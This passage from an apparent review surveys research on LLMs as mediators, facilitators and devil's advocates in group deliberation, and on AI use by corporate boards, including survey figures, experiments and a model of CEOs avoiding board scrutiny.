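The researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question, then estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave them a weight of 0.29. The statements revised after the critiques gave them a weight of 0.36, more than their proportional share.

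Although the minority gained influence over the text, opinions tended to move towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This shift could be healthy persuasion. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements on its side, though this does not rule out other kinds of pressure.

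Placing a statement on a line also doesn't show what it commits people to. A measure of how strongly each sentence favours closure could easily give the same score to "closure, with attention to transport" and "closure once a bus service is running", although the clinic's medical director voted only for the second.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. It met for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, and agreement within groups rose again. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that views in separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of prisoners, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Members could learn only from each other's opinions, because the assembly did not include the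 expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

### Objections to machine-made common ground

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their positions by reasoning with each other. Volpe points out that Habermas did not say deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. On this view, a system named after Habermas that searches for the statement most people will endorse is based on a misreading of his work.

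The developers reply that a member can endorse a statement without agreeing with all of it, because they may accept it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues suggests that a system could produce statements such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y". This is a good answer about what a mediator could do, but the researchers trained the version they tested to win endorsement, so the training rewarded plain statements of disagreement only if members happened to like them. Other tools have the opposite aim. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, which has people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike, an approach that also suits large consultations.

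*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Palomo Hernández's argument that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler, Evans and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that an explicit voting rule at least makes that choice visible, and that a group could pick a rule that gives minorities more weight. They also suggest showing members the rankings the system predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This would be especially useful for people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences LLMs may predict less accurately. However, a chair who chooses the voting rule after reading the opinions will have a good idea of who will win.

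Oleart and Palomo Hernández object more broadly that such tools treat political conflict as a technical problem and cut out the organisations that normally stand between people and decisions. The clinic's staff representative could make a similar objection, because she loses some of her power to bargain for staff if managers collect their opinions directly and an LLM writes up "the staff view". Tessler, Evans and colleagues answer that the system should only make proposals, which people remain free to reject. That protects people who can vote on the proposal, but it doesn't help a representative whom the process has bypassed.

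The developers acknowledge several practical weaknesses as well:

- **The system does not check facts.** If all five committee members leave out the damaged foundations, the statement will too.
- **It assumes that people are sincere.** The finance director could write as though he would never accept a bus subsidy, hoping to pull the compromise his way. Because the system uses rankings, he gains little by exaggerating how strongly he feels, but he can still misreport which options he prefers.
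- **Members don't meet.** This may make people more candid, but it gives them no chance to build trust. Trust matters more to five colleagues who must carry out a closure together than to strangers discussing the voting age.
- **Large groups may get bland statements.** Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. They have not yet shown that this works.

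*Habermolt* adds that with hundreds of participants, the constraint is people's time rather than the mediator. Most have limited time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would save time, but people who send a representative don't hear the arguments that might have changed their minds.

The citizens' assembly reproduced the main findings with a better sample, but this result came from the team that built the system. In 2026 that team still listed it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

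### The Turku experiment

*Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-assisted deliberation that researchers at the University of Turku in Finland held on how their university should regulate AI in its courses. In April 2026, 470 students met on Zoom in 86 groups for about two hours. They questioned experts and a purpose-built AI agent, and each group then wrote three recommendations for the university's new guidelines. A trained human facilitator led every group. Members tried to reach consensus and could vote as a last resort.

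In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe an experiment that independently varied the use of AI for learning about the subject and for integrating members' viewpoints. Other studies tend to combine these uses. The four resulting combinations let the researchers test whether an AI that informs people has a different effect from one that merges their proposals.

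Kulha and colleagues' June 2026 report leaves the effects of the AI to a later publication. Across the whole event, students rated their opportunity to express opinions at an average of 9.0 out of 10 and the fairness of the drafting at 8.4. These averages combine the different versions of the process, so readers cannot tell from them whether AI helped.

### When members have the facts but don't use them

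The Habermas Machine can only combine what members write down, and members often leave out the information the others most need. Psychologists study this omission with hidden-profile tasks, like the one in Córdova and colleagues' experiment.

In a simplified case, five sensible people are choosing between two cities. The better city has six advantages. Everyone knows one of them, and each of the other five is known to a different person. The worse city has three advantages, which everyone knows. Each person therefore sees two advantages for the better city and three for the worse one, so in a vote before discussion all five choose the worse city. Averaging their judgements would not help, because they all make the same error.

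*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, by Alsobay and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. A good fact about a city scored 1, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −1. Eldoron was the best choice on all 30 facts, with a score of 6 against 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But each member had only some of the facts, and these favoured Myloria, which scored 3 while neither of the other cities scored more than 2.

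The researchers randomly assigned groups to one of four conditions. Some had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

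| Help | Every member shared at least one fact | Group chose Eldoron | Scoring the shared facts would have chosen Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| LLM facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the LLM mentioned about 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending significantly more messages. The most likely reason is that the LLM addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. The extra facts came mainly from the quietest members. Participants rated the LLM better than the human facilitators at drawing out information, but also more distracting.

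The choices did not improve, as the differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could easily be due to chance. The table suggests two reasons. First, most of the additional facts were not the ones that mattered. Even a group that scored its shared facts perfectly would have chosen Eldoron only slightly more often with the LLM (63%) than without help (60%). Second, groups made poor use of the facts they had. Those with the LLM chose Eldoron only 23% of the time, rather than 63%.

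Members seem to have kept giving extra weight to the city they first preferred. A one-point change in Myloria's score affected the choice between Myloria and Eldoron 86% more than the same change in Eldoron's. Alsobay and colleagues also suggest that sharing more facts left less time to discuss them. They chose not to ask the LLM to propose a decision, so that groups would feel the choice was theirs. An LLM that pointed out the implications of the facts might have done better, but it might also have led groups towards a wrong answer with more authority.

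An LLM facilitator can sometimes improve a group's decision. In the later experiment by Córdova and colleagues, GPT-5 raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate. That experiment used a newer model, groups of three instead of five, and a bonus that depended on everyone choosing correctly. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Getting the head of estates to mention the surveyor's note is therefore not enough for the clinic committee. A facilitator could then ask each member to estimate the repair cost again, and ask anyone whose estimate hasn't changed why the damaged foundations make no difference.

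### Dividing money between charities

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM facilitators on how to divide money between charities, a question that, unlike a hidden-profile task, has no best answer. The two Google DeepMind studies had 879 participant entries, including 33 from people who took part twice. Participants worked in groups of three and helped decide how to split a real $7,200 between nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget between three of the charities, discussed it by text for up to five minutes, and privately divided it again.

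The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same simple instructions. The second used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for specific problems in the conversation, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but there was hardly any room for an increase because the median consensus score after discussion without a facilitator was already 100 out of 100. Parisi and colleagues had also told participants that groups with more consensus would have more say over the real donations, which gave everyone a reason to compromise. The result is good evidence that people who already agree don't need a facilitator's help to do so, but we can learn little from it about whether a facilitator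 would help a finance director and a staff representative who disagree.

Participants preferred having a facilitator anyway, especially those who cared more about the outcome. They did so even when the facilitator wrote a lot. In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per five-minute discussion, about five times as much as the three humans combined. Haiku wrote less than half as much as either model, and participants liked it least.

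#### Shifts in where the money went

Consensus barely changed, but some of the allocations did. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose the fund.

Parisi and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests that the cause is the facilitator repeating an early proposal. If one member proposes giving a charity only 10% before the others have named a figure, and the facilitator writes "so far we have a proposal of 10%", a passing remark becomes the number that everyone argues about. This would be anchoring, the bias that a chatbot reduced in BIT's question about births, except that here the facilitator supplies the anchor.

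The analysis was exploratory, so the pattern needs another test. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 chances to find a shift by luck, but the reported p-values for this charity are below 0.001 and would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. The explanation from the transcripts is less certain than the shift itself, because the researchers did not experimentally control what the facilitators repeated.

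A board could look for such a shift by comparing directors' private allocations before and after the discussion, and by checking whether its AI facilitator had restated some proposals and not others. It would miss the shift if it judged the facilitator only by how often directors agreed.

#### Feeling included

Many people who preferred a facilitator said it had made the discussion more inclusive. Inclusiveness was the second most common theme both among those who chose the summariser (90 mentions, after 141 for the structure it gave the conversation) and among those who chose the problem-spotter (106, after 134 for its questions). But the facilitators did not spread participation more evenly. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter. Groups with either facilitator sent about 14 messages in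 total, compared with 15 without one. People's ratings of how heard they felt, given straight after each round, were no higher either.

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That is a little strong, because message counts don't measure influence. Someone who sends two messages and sees the facilitator take both seriously may have more influence than someone who sends six that everybody ignores. Still, the counts show that a chair should not take members' praise for an inclusive meeting as evidence that the quiet ones spoke more.

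Several differences might explain why more groups heard from every member in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. Its groups were larger, had twice as long to talk, and had a facilitator explicitly told to make sure everyone contributed. In a group of three with five minutes to talk, it is harder to stay silent unnoticed, and there is less time to encourage quiet members to speak.

### LLMs that argue the other side

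Groups can also agree too soon. A mediator then has no disagreement to work on, and a facilitator that tracks the discussion will record that everyone agrees. The traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. People dislike the job because colleagues may hold it against them, a risk that an LLM doesn't face.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues with an LLM devil's advocate in groups of two or three. Small groups are a sensible place to try one, because one quiet member can leave a proposal unopposed. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, an LLM's counterarguments improved satisfaction, but the groups still usually did what their senior members wanted.

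A devil's advocate improves a board's decisions if it corrects more wrong ones than it spoils right ones. Suppose a board makes 100 decisions, each between two options, and gets 60 right. An LLM that argues against every choice persuades the board to reverse a fifth of them, regardless of whether they were right. This corrects 8 of the 40 wrong decisions but spoils 12 of the 60 right ones, so the board is right 56 times. If better objections lead the board to reverse 30% of the wrong decisions and only 10% of the right ones, it corrects 12, spoils 6 and is right 66 times.

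A group that is usually right therefore needs objections that are more persuasive when it is wrong. An LLM can endlessly produce general arguments that could apply to any proposal, such as "have we considered the reputational risk?" An objection based on the surveyor's note is persuasive only because the foundations are damaged, but the LLM can raise it only if someone has given it the full papers. Members also know that a devil's advocate would object to anything, so they learn nothing from the fact that it objects. If the head of estates objected, they would learn that somebody who knows the building is worried.

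The problem-spotting facilitator in Parisi and colleagues' study was a milder challenger, since it asked for reasons instead of taking the other side. Its most common trigger was people agreeing too early or without justification, which it flagged 636 times over 225 discussions. The final level of consensus hardly changed. The charity task cannot show whether any of that agreement was premature, because it had no right answer and many participants may have wanted the same thing.

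When an LLM questions a group in a short meeting, every question leaves the members less time for their own discussion. An LLM acting as devil's advocate could instead submit one written page before the vote. Members could then answer the points that seem serious and record their answers in the minutes.

### Rehearsing a discussion with simulated people

If AI representatives can deliberate for people, an organisation might simulate a meeting instead of holding it. A board could, for instance, rehearse a difficult decision with simulated directors to find out where the real ones would disagree. This works only if the simulated directors disagree about as much as the real ones do.

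In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) checked this against transcripts of real groups solving a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, who also devised the number puzzle described earlier. In the usual version, you see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and must say which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but most people choose E and 4.

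Shao recreated 100 of the groups with one simulated member for each real member. Each started from the answer its human counterpart gave before the discussion, so the simulation began with the same disagreements. The simulated members all ran on one DeepSeek model, in either an ordinary chat mode or a mode that reasons at length before answering.

The share of human groups that reached full consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how Shao treated the roughly one-fifth of people who never posted a message. Simulated members almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which every human took part. Of those, 51.1% ended in full consensus, against 85.2% of their simulated versions in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the results, but the planned one, using all 100 groups, gave larger gaps.

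The simulated groups could agree on a wrong answer. Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. In reasoning mode, the groups still reached full consensus 98.7% of the time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

The simulated members may hardly have been deliberating in reasoning mode. When Shao hid members' messages from each other, consensus in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so those members had been influencing one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so most of that agreement came from copies of one model reaching the same answer separately, which is the problem of correlated error again. A chair watching such a rehearsal could mistake these matching answers for five directors persuading each other.

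The finding may not extend to every subject. It comes from one logic puzzle and mainly one model, though a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more than the humans did. Shao, by contrast, found too little convergence on a subjective task. Simulated directors might therefore agree too readily about the repair cost and argue for too long about what patients are owed. Either way, their level of agreement is a poor predictor of agreement in the real meeting. A rehearsal could still help collect objections, which the real directors can judge on their merits.

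### Matching the role to the disagreement

When members disagree because they have different information, a facilitator is the natural choice. There is fairly good evidence that an LLM can bring more facts into the discussion, but mixed evidence that groups then make better decisions. A mediator is a poor substitute because it might find a statement that all five committee members endorse even though the repair estimate in it is wrong by £2 million, and they would then be less inclined to recheck the figure.

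When values or interests clash, members can know the same facts and still disagree, so a facilitator that collects more facts will eventually stop helping. A mediator could help by searching for a package that each side prefers to continuing the dispute, such as a closure combined with a guaranteed bus service. The Habermas Machine is the best evidence for this, although its participants had no budgets or jobs at risk. If no such package exists, the group should vote, because a mediator trained to win endorsement may produce only vague wording.

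A dissenter is useful when a committee reaches agreement with suspicious ease. The committee can check for this by comparing members' private judgements with what they say at the meeting. If their private estimates of the repair cost range from £2 million to £6 million and nobody mentions it, someone should raise the discrepancy. But if everyone has taken a wrong figure from the same AI summary, a dissenter that has read only that summary will not find the mistake either.

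The committee might therefore use a facilitator until members have shared the facts, then hear the objections, and only then ask a mediator for a draft. Before approving the draft, each member could privately write down what the draft would require if the bus company refused to run the service. If the finance director writes "we close anyway" and the medical director writes "we stay open", they have not agreed yet.

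## AI in the boardroom

A company's board appoints, advises and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest decisions. Most directors do this part-time. Before each meeting they receive a "board book" of reports, accounts and proposals, and many now use AI to help them read it.

### What directors use AI for

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how common AI use is in boardrooms. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports a figure of 82% from the publisher's survey with the Diligent Institute. But in Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance, most respondents from public companies did not know whether their board had used AI for its meetings.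 A fourth survey, *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), covers organisations ranging from listed companies to housing cooperatives.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI for board work | Rules for directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 531 directors, chief executives, company secretaries and administrators | 92% of directors | 60% of directors have no formal board policy |
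| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% | 54% have no guidance |
| Deloitte | Mostly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, from 92 public and 14 private companies | 71% at public companies unsure | 51% of public companies have no board-specific policy |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members | 73%, including people still experimenting | 14% have clear guidelines |

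Much of the gap arises because directors were describing their own AI use, while Deloitte's respondents were mostly answering for other people. A company secretary who sends out the board book can't see a director paste it into ChatGPT, so more than 80% of directors could be using AI without most secretaries knowing. That should worry a chair more than the level of use does, because she can't allow for errors in AI summaries if she doesn't know that directors are reading them.

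Two of the surveys also come from companies that sell software for boards, OnBoard and Diligent. OnBoard's report ends with a pitch for its own AI product. *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight* (Schindlinger, 2026) reports the 82% figure on a Diligent page, where a banner advertises an "AI Board Member" with the promise that directors will know "nothing was missed".

The companies' commercial interest is a reason to check what they infer from their figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. OnBoard claims there is a more than 90% chance that several members of a given board have run the board book through a consumer AI tool in the past three months. It found that 54% of directors who use AI summarise board documents with it, which is about half of all directors. If each director decides independently, the chance that at least two members of an eight-person board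 do so is about 96%. But directors on the same board tend to share habits and rules, so some boards probably have many such members and others none. The calculation also assumes that every tool is a consumer one and that everything directors did in the past six months also happened in the past three.

Headline adoption figures also include directors who have barely started using AI. In *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member, 2025), 66% of directors had used AI for board work, but nearly half of those users described themselves as "dabbling".

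The Norwegian figures probably overstate use too. Lang and colleagues distributed their survey to an estimated 70,000 people, partly through the customers of Orgbrain, a board-software company that helped run the study. About 1% gave usable answers, and more than half of them used AI every day. The researchers call the result an upper bound.

In the Norwegian survey, 43% of directors who used AI for board work used it to draft communications and 40% to read or summarise papers in advance, but only 20% used it to assess risks and 19% to plan for different scenarios. Four in five said it saved them preparation time, but only about a quarter said it made them better at spotting risks.

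Just over half of respondents were comfortable with AI supporting decisions, but only 13% were comfortable with AI making them, and training made little difference. Lang and colleagues interpret this as a principled belief in human judgement. That may be right, but the belief offers little protection from automation bias. A director who would never let an AI system vote can still accept the repair cost in its summary without checking it, and vote on that basis.

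Some advice to boards could make such errors harder to catch. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* recommends that directors begin by using the same LLM for a few meetings, write their own prompts and compare notes afterwards. This is a sensible way to learn a tool, but comparing notes will not expose an error that all their summaries share, so at least one director should read the original papers.

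### Executives and Nvidia's share price

Preparing with AI could make directors better informed, or only more confident. Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, tested this with about 300 executives. The executives saw Nvidia's recent share price and forecast the price a month later. Some then consulted ChatGPT while others talked to their peers, and everyone gave a revised forecast.

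The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic than those who talked to peers. Their forecasts were also more precise but had larger errors. False precision is a particular problem in a boardroom because colleagues often treat it as a sign of careful work. Nobody can forecast a share price to the cent, but a director who expects $141.37 seems to have done a calculation that a director who expects "about $140" has not.

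Talking with peers may have helped because peers disagree. Someone who expects the price to rise and meets a colleague who expects it to fall learns that the question is harder than she thought. ChatGPT gives one fluent answer, which may extend the trend if the price has been climbing recently. The experiment did not isolate either explanation.

The experiment also used only one stock, Nvidia, and a horizon of one month. This limits its finding on accuracy more than its findings on optimism and precision, because only accuracy depends on what the price did next. Had the price soared, the more optimistic forecasts would have been closer. The 300 forecasts are also not 300 independent tests, because one piece of news about the company can make most of them wrong together. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that ChatGPT changes how executives forecast, but weak evidence that it generally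 makes their forecasts worse. Testing whether it does would take forecasts for many companies over several years.

### ChatGPT in a shoe company's meetings

*When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, 2025) describes about a year of trials, beginning in October 2023, at Giesswein, an Austrian wool sneaker company with revenue of $85 million. The trials involved the executive team, which runs the company day to day, not a board of outside directors. During the trials, the team decided to close the company's Austrian factory, sell another in Slovakia and enter the American market.

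The researchers used ChatGPT in three ways. Before some meetings, they gave it the agenda, asked which questions to discuss, and shared its suggestions as each item came up. During others, they wrote prompts in response to the conversation. When the executives discussed an underused production line, for instance, ChatGPT listed other products they could make from the same material, including woollen blankets, which the team had already considered. After some meetings, the researchers used ChatGPT to answer questions that had been raised, such as how to enter the American market.

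Pasting the agenda or the executives' questions into ChatGPT produced suggestions that the team found obvious. The output became useful when an adviser with experience in strategy, but no special knowledge of the company, guided ChatGPT through a longer exchange. This makes it hard to tell how much ChatGPT contributed, because an experienced strategist who spends a year asking a management team good questions might help the team without any AI.

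ChatGPT was clumsy to use, which helped the executives, who had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. Waiting for its answers and reading through its long lists interrupted them and made them reconsider points they would normally have passed over. Stadler and Reeves think this mattered most in the discussion about closing the factory, which had stood at the company's headquarters for more than 50 years. Here the AI seems to have brought out differences that habit had hidden. A scheduled pause, or a new colleague who asked basic questions, might have done the same, but the trials didn't compare ChatGPT with either.

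The team also began to rely on ChatGPT's lists to cover everything important. Before one announcement, ChatGPT listed a wide range of points to deal with but left out the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but this time nobody did, and they had to sort out the problem afterwards. Stadler and Reeves call this a "completeness illusion". It is an error of omission, and a product marketed to directors with the promise that nothing was missed seems likely to encourage it.

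Stadler and Reeves judged the benefits largely from their own observations and interviews with the two brothers who run the company. They report, for example, that ChatGPT gave "accurate-enough" estimates of the cost of refurbishing the Slovak factory. But the company decided to sell the factory, so the executives may never have found out what the work would have cost. A study of one company using an early version of ChatGPT can show that these effects happen, but not how often.

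### An AI board against six human ones

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) compared six boards of human executives with one made up entirely of AI agents, which are AI systems that act with some independence. The researchers came from INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. All seven boards worked on the same business case. The AI agents deliberated among themselves and used a structured memory to keep track of the discussion.

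Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, gives more detail. Each board had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, which produced a transcript. Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria:

- the quality of the decision
- how easily the company could carry it out
- how much the board learned together
- how far directors took part
- the use of facts
- the fairness and inclusiveness of the process
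- how deeply the board explored the issues
- how well the chair performed

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost everything. Assessors said the human boards kept going over their options, made little use of the board papers and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board quoted figures from the papers, reconciled conflicting numbers and attached conditions and next steps to its decisions. It was weak in the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

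With only one AI board, though, it is hard to know how much of this was luck. If all seven boards were equally good, the AI board would still have a one-in-seven chance of coming top, or about 14%, and researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they rule out chance. Its wins on eight criteria aren't independent of each other either, because the same assessors scored the same meeting each time, and a clear transcript probably raises every score. A wide margin would be more convincing than first place. Better still, the researchers could run the AI board a hundred times, which would cost far less than convening a hundred human boards.

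The case favoured the AI. In a set business case, nearly everything a board needs is in the documents, and LLMs are best at reading documents quickly. Much of what a real director contributes isn't in the documents. The clinic committee's staff representative knew about the bus route because she talks to people, and an AI board with the same 300 pages would have produced a well-organised decision without that knowledge. The human executives also had less reason to prepare for an imaginary company than for one that could dismiss them.

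The scores for participation and inclusiveness are also difficult to interpret. An assessor might give full marks for inclusion to a meeting in which AI agents take turns perfectly but don't contribute different knowledge or interests. As in Shao's simulations, the agents' agreement may show only that copies of one model produce similar answers.

The assessors also could not observe whether the AI board's decision would have worked, because the company never carried it out. The experiment supports only the claim that an AI board can produce a clear and well-documented discussion of a written case. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* sensibly concludes that such boards can help directors rehearse a discussion and test their options. It also predicts that companies that bring AI into governance will outpace those that don't, but one afternoon's case study is not evidence for that.

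The article also cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive with a board of ten could agree while thinking that AI would outperform only the weakest director. In OnBoard's survey, 87% of respondents said their board had at least one ineffective member, so the poll may reflect the weakness of some directors more than the quality of AI advice.

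#### Kazakhstan's voting AI

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. Most AI in boardrooms summarises or advises, and directors can ignore it, whereas a vote can decide the outcome.

The power of an AI system's vote depends on how the other directors vote and who controls the system. Suppose a board has four human directors and one AI system. When the humans split two against two, the AI system decides the matter, which happens most often on questions that divide people. If management also chooses which documents the system receives and who maintains it, management may in effect have gained a vote on the board meant to supervise it.

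A human director who casts the deciding vote can explain it to the losing side and hear their response, and she risks her career or reputation if she is wrong. An LLM can generate reasons for its vote, but it faces no such risk. A board that wanted the AI's analysis without giving it the deciding vote could ask for a written recommendation and let the human directors break the tie.

### Why a chief executive might stop asking the board

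AI can also change what information a board receives. Ferreira and Li (2026) examine this with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*. The model starts from a conflict between the board's roles as the chief executive's adviser and as the body that can dismiss her. When she asks for help, she reveals to the people who judge her that she needed it.

Suppose first that everyone knows what everyone else can do. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the chief executive can solve any problem no harder than her knowledge level. If that level is 0.5, she solves half of the problems and takes the rest to the board. If she then gets an AI system that can solve problems up to difficulty 0.8, it handles those between 0.5 and 0.8, and the board hears about the hardest 20 out of 100 problems instead of the hardest 50. This drop is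 harmless because those 20 are the ones that need the directors' help.

In the full model, trouble arises from uncertainty. Nobody knows how able the chief executive is or how hard a problem is, and she learns only whether she can solve a given problem. The AI always offers an answer, but she can't be sure it is right.

If the chief executive goes to the board, the directors learn that she was stuck. They first expected her knowledge to be 0.5, the average, but less knowledgeable executives get stuck more often, so they lower their estimate to one-third. (If her knowledge is z, her chance of being stuck is 1 − z, and weighting every possible z by that chance gives an average of 1/3.) A new chief executive would have an expected knowledge of 0.5, so a board that is free to act will replace the current one.

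#### A worked example

The chief executive will therefore ask for help only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

where w is the bonus she gets if the problem is solved and B is what keeping her job is worth to her. The board's help works with probability 1 − η, and π is the probability that the board is independent enough to dismiss her. The AI can solve a problem that has defeated her with probability κ. The left side is what she can expect if she asks the board, and the right side is what she can expect if she quietly uses the AI.

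In Ferreira and Li's example, the CEO's job is worth 4.8 to her and her bonus is worth 4 (both figures are multiplied by 100 for easier reading). The board's help works 60% of the time. Without AI, the best arrangement for shareholders is a board with a 50% chance of being tough enough to dismiss her. Asking for help is then worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = 4.8 to her. If she stays quiet, she keeps her job but earns no bonus, which is also worth 4.8, so she is just willing to ask.

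If she also has an AI system that can solve 20% of the problems she can't, staying quiet becomes worth 0.2 × 4 + 4.8 = 5.6, and she stops asking the board for help. The board's help is three times as likely to work, but she prefers the AI because using it cannot get her fired.

In the model, shareholders could get the CEO to consult the board instead of the AI by raising her bonus to 6, but this would cost them more than it is worth. Their best response is to appoint a friendlier board. The chance that she is dismissed when she asks for help then falls from 50% to about 28%, and her bonus falls to 3.3. She takes her problems to the directors, as she did before the AI was available. The AI's availability causes the harm, even though she doesn't end up using it in place of the board.

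The company now keeps weak chief executives more often. They gain nothing overall, because lower pay cancels out the benefit of a safer job. With these numbers, the company's expected profit falls by only about 0.1%, but Ferreira and Li chose them to show the mechanism, not to describe a real company.

In the model, AI has different effects when it makes the chief executive herself more skilled. The company gains because she solves more problems. But she also needs a smaller bonus to make an effort, and with less to gain from solving a problem, she has less reason to risk asking for help, so the best board is again a friendlier one.

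#### When the board uses AI too

Directors might also use AI to give better advice. This makes an executive more willing to ask them for help, so shareholders can choose a more independent board. But equal improvements in the AI's help and the board's do not cancel out. Suppose the AI's chance of solving her problem rises from 0 to 20% and the board's rises from 60% to 80%. The board's lead is still 60 points, but the best bonus is a sixth lower than before, which makes her less willing to ask. As long as the best arrangement is a board that sometimes dismisses weak executives, the probability of a tough board also falls by a sixth. The effect reverses only if the board's chance improves by sufficiently more than the AI's.

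Directors might also use AI to discover problems that the chief executive has not mentioned, but this makes no difference in the model. Shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for her to report her problems willingly, so there is nothing left to discover. Ferreira and Li accept that the result would change if the board could prove that she had withheld information and her contract penalised it. Real boards can sometimes do this, and a chief executive who hides a failing project may lose her job for hiding it, whatever the directors think of her ability.

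#### Where the model might fail

The model assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI. The AI in the first example, which solves problems of difficulty up to 0.8, would on average solve 64% (0.8 squared) of the problems that defeat a chief executive of unknown ability. The board in the second example succeeds only 60% of the time. A chief executive with that AI would never ask that board, however friendly it was. As AI improves, the assumption becomes harder to defend for problems that AI can analyse from documents, though directors may keep an advantage where the answer depends on contacts or trust.

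Ferreira and Li also treat the board as a single person, which leaves out disagreement among directors. They assume that shareholders cannot stop the chief executive from using AI, and that she knows when she is stuck. The last assumption is doubtful. Ferreira and Li themselves cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They were more confident but were right less often. A chief executive in that position hasn't noticed her ignorance, so she isn't concealing it from the board, and she would see no reason to ask even a friendlier board for help.

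No one has yet tested the model's predictions of friendlier boards, less frequent dismissals and lower pay for chief executives. Testing them would be difficult because companies whose chief executives adopt AI usually change in other ways at the same time. Even so, the model describes a way of hiding disagreement that surveys of directors would miss, because directors can't disagree about a problem they have never heard of.

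There may be remedies with fewer drawbacks than a weaker board. A chair could require the chief executive, whatever her ability, to bring one unsolved problem to every meeting. Asking for help would then reveal less about her ability, although it would take some of the directors' time. She could also bring the AI's advice, so that the board could judge it instead of competing with it.

### Independent judgement, confidentiality and records

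Directors remain legally responsible for their decisions when they use AI. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They can still take advice, and boards routinely rely on accountants and lawyers. But directors can question an accountant about her figures, and she is bound by professional standards. A director who has read only an LLM's summary might struggle to explain what she relied on, or why she thought it complete.

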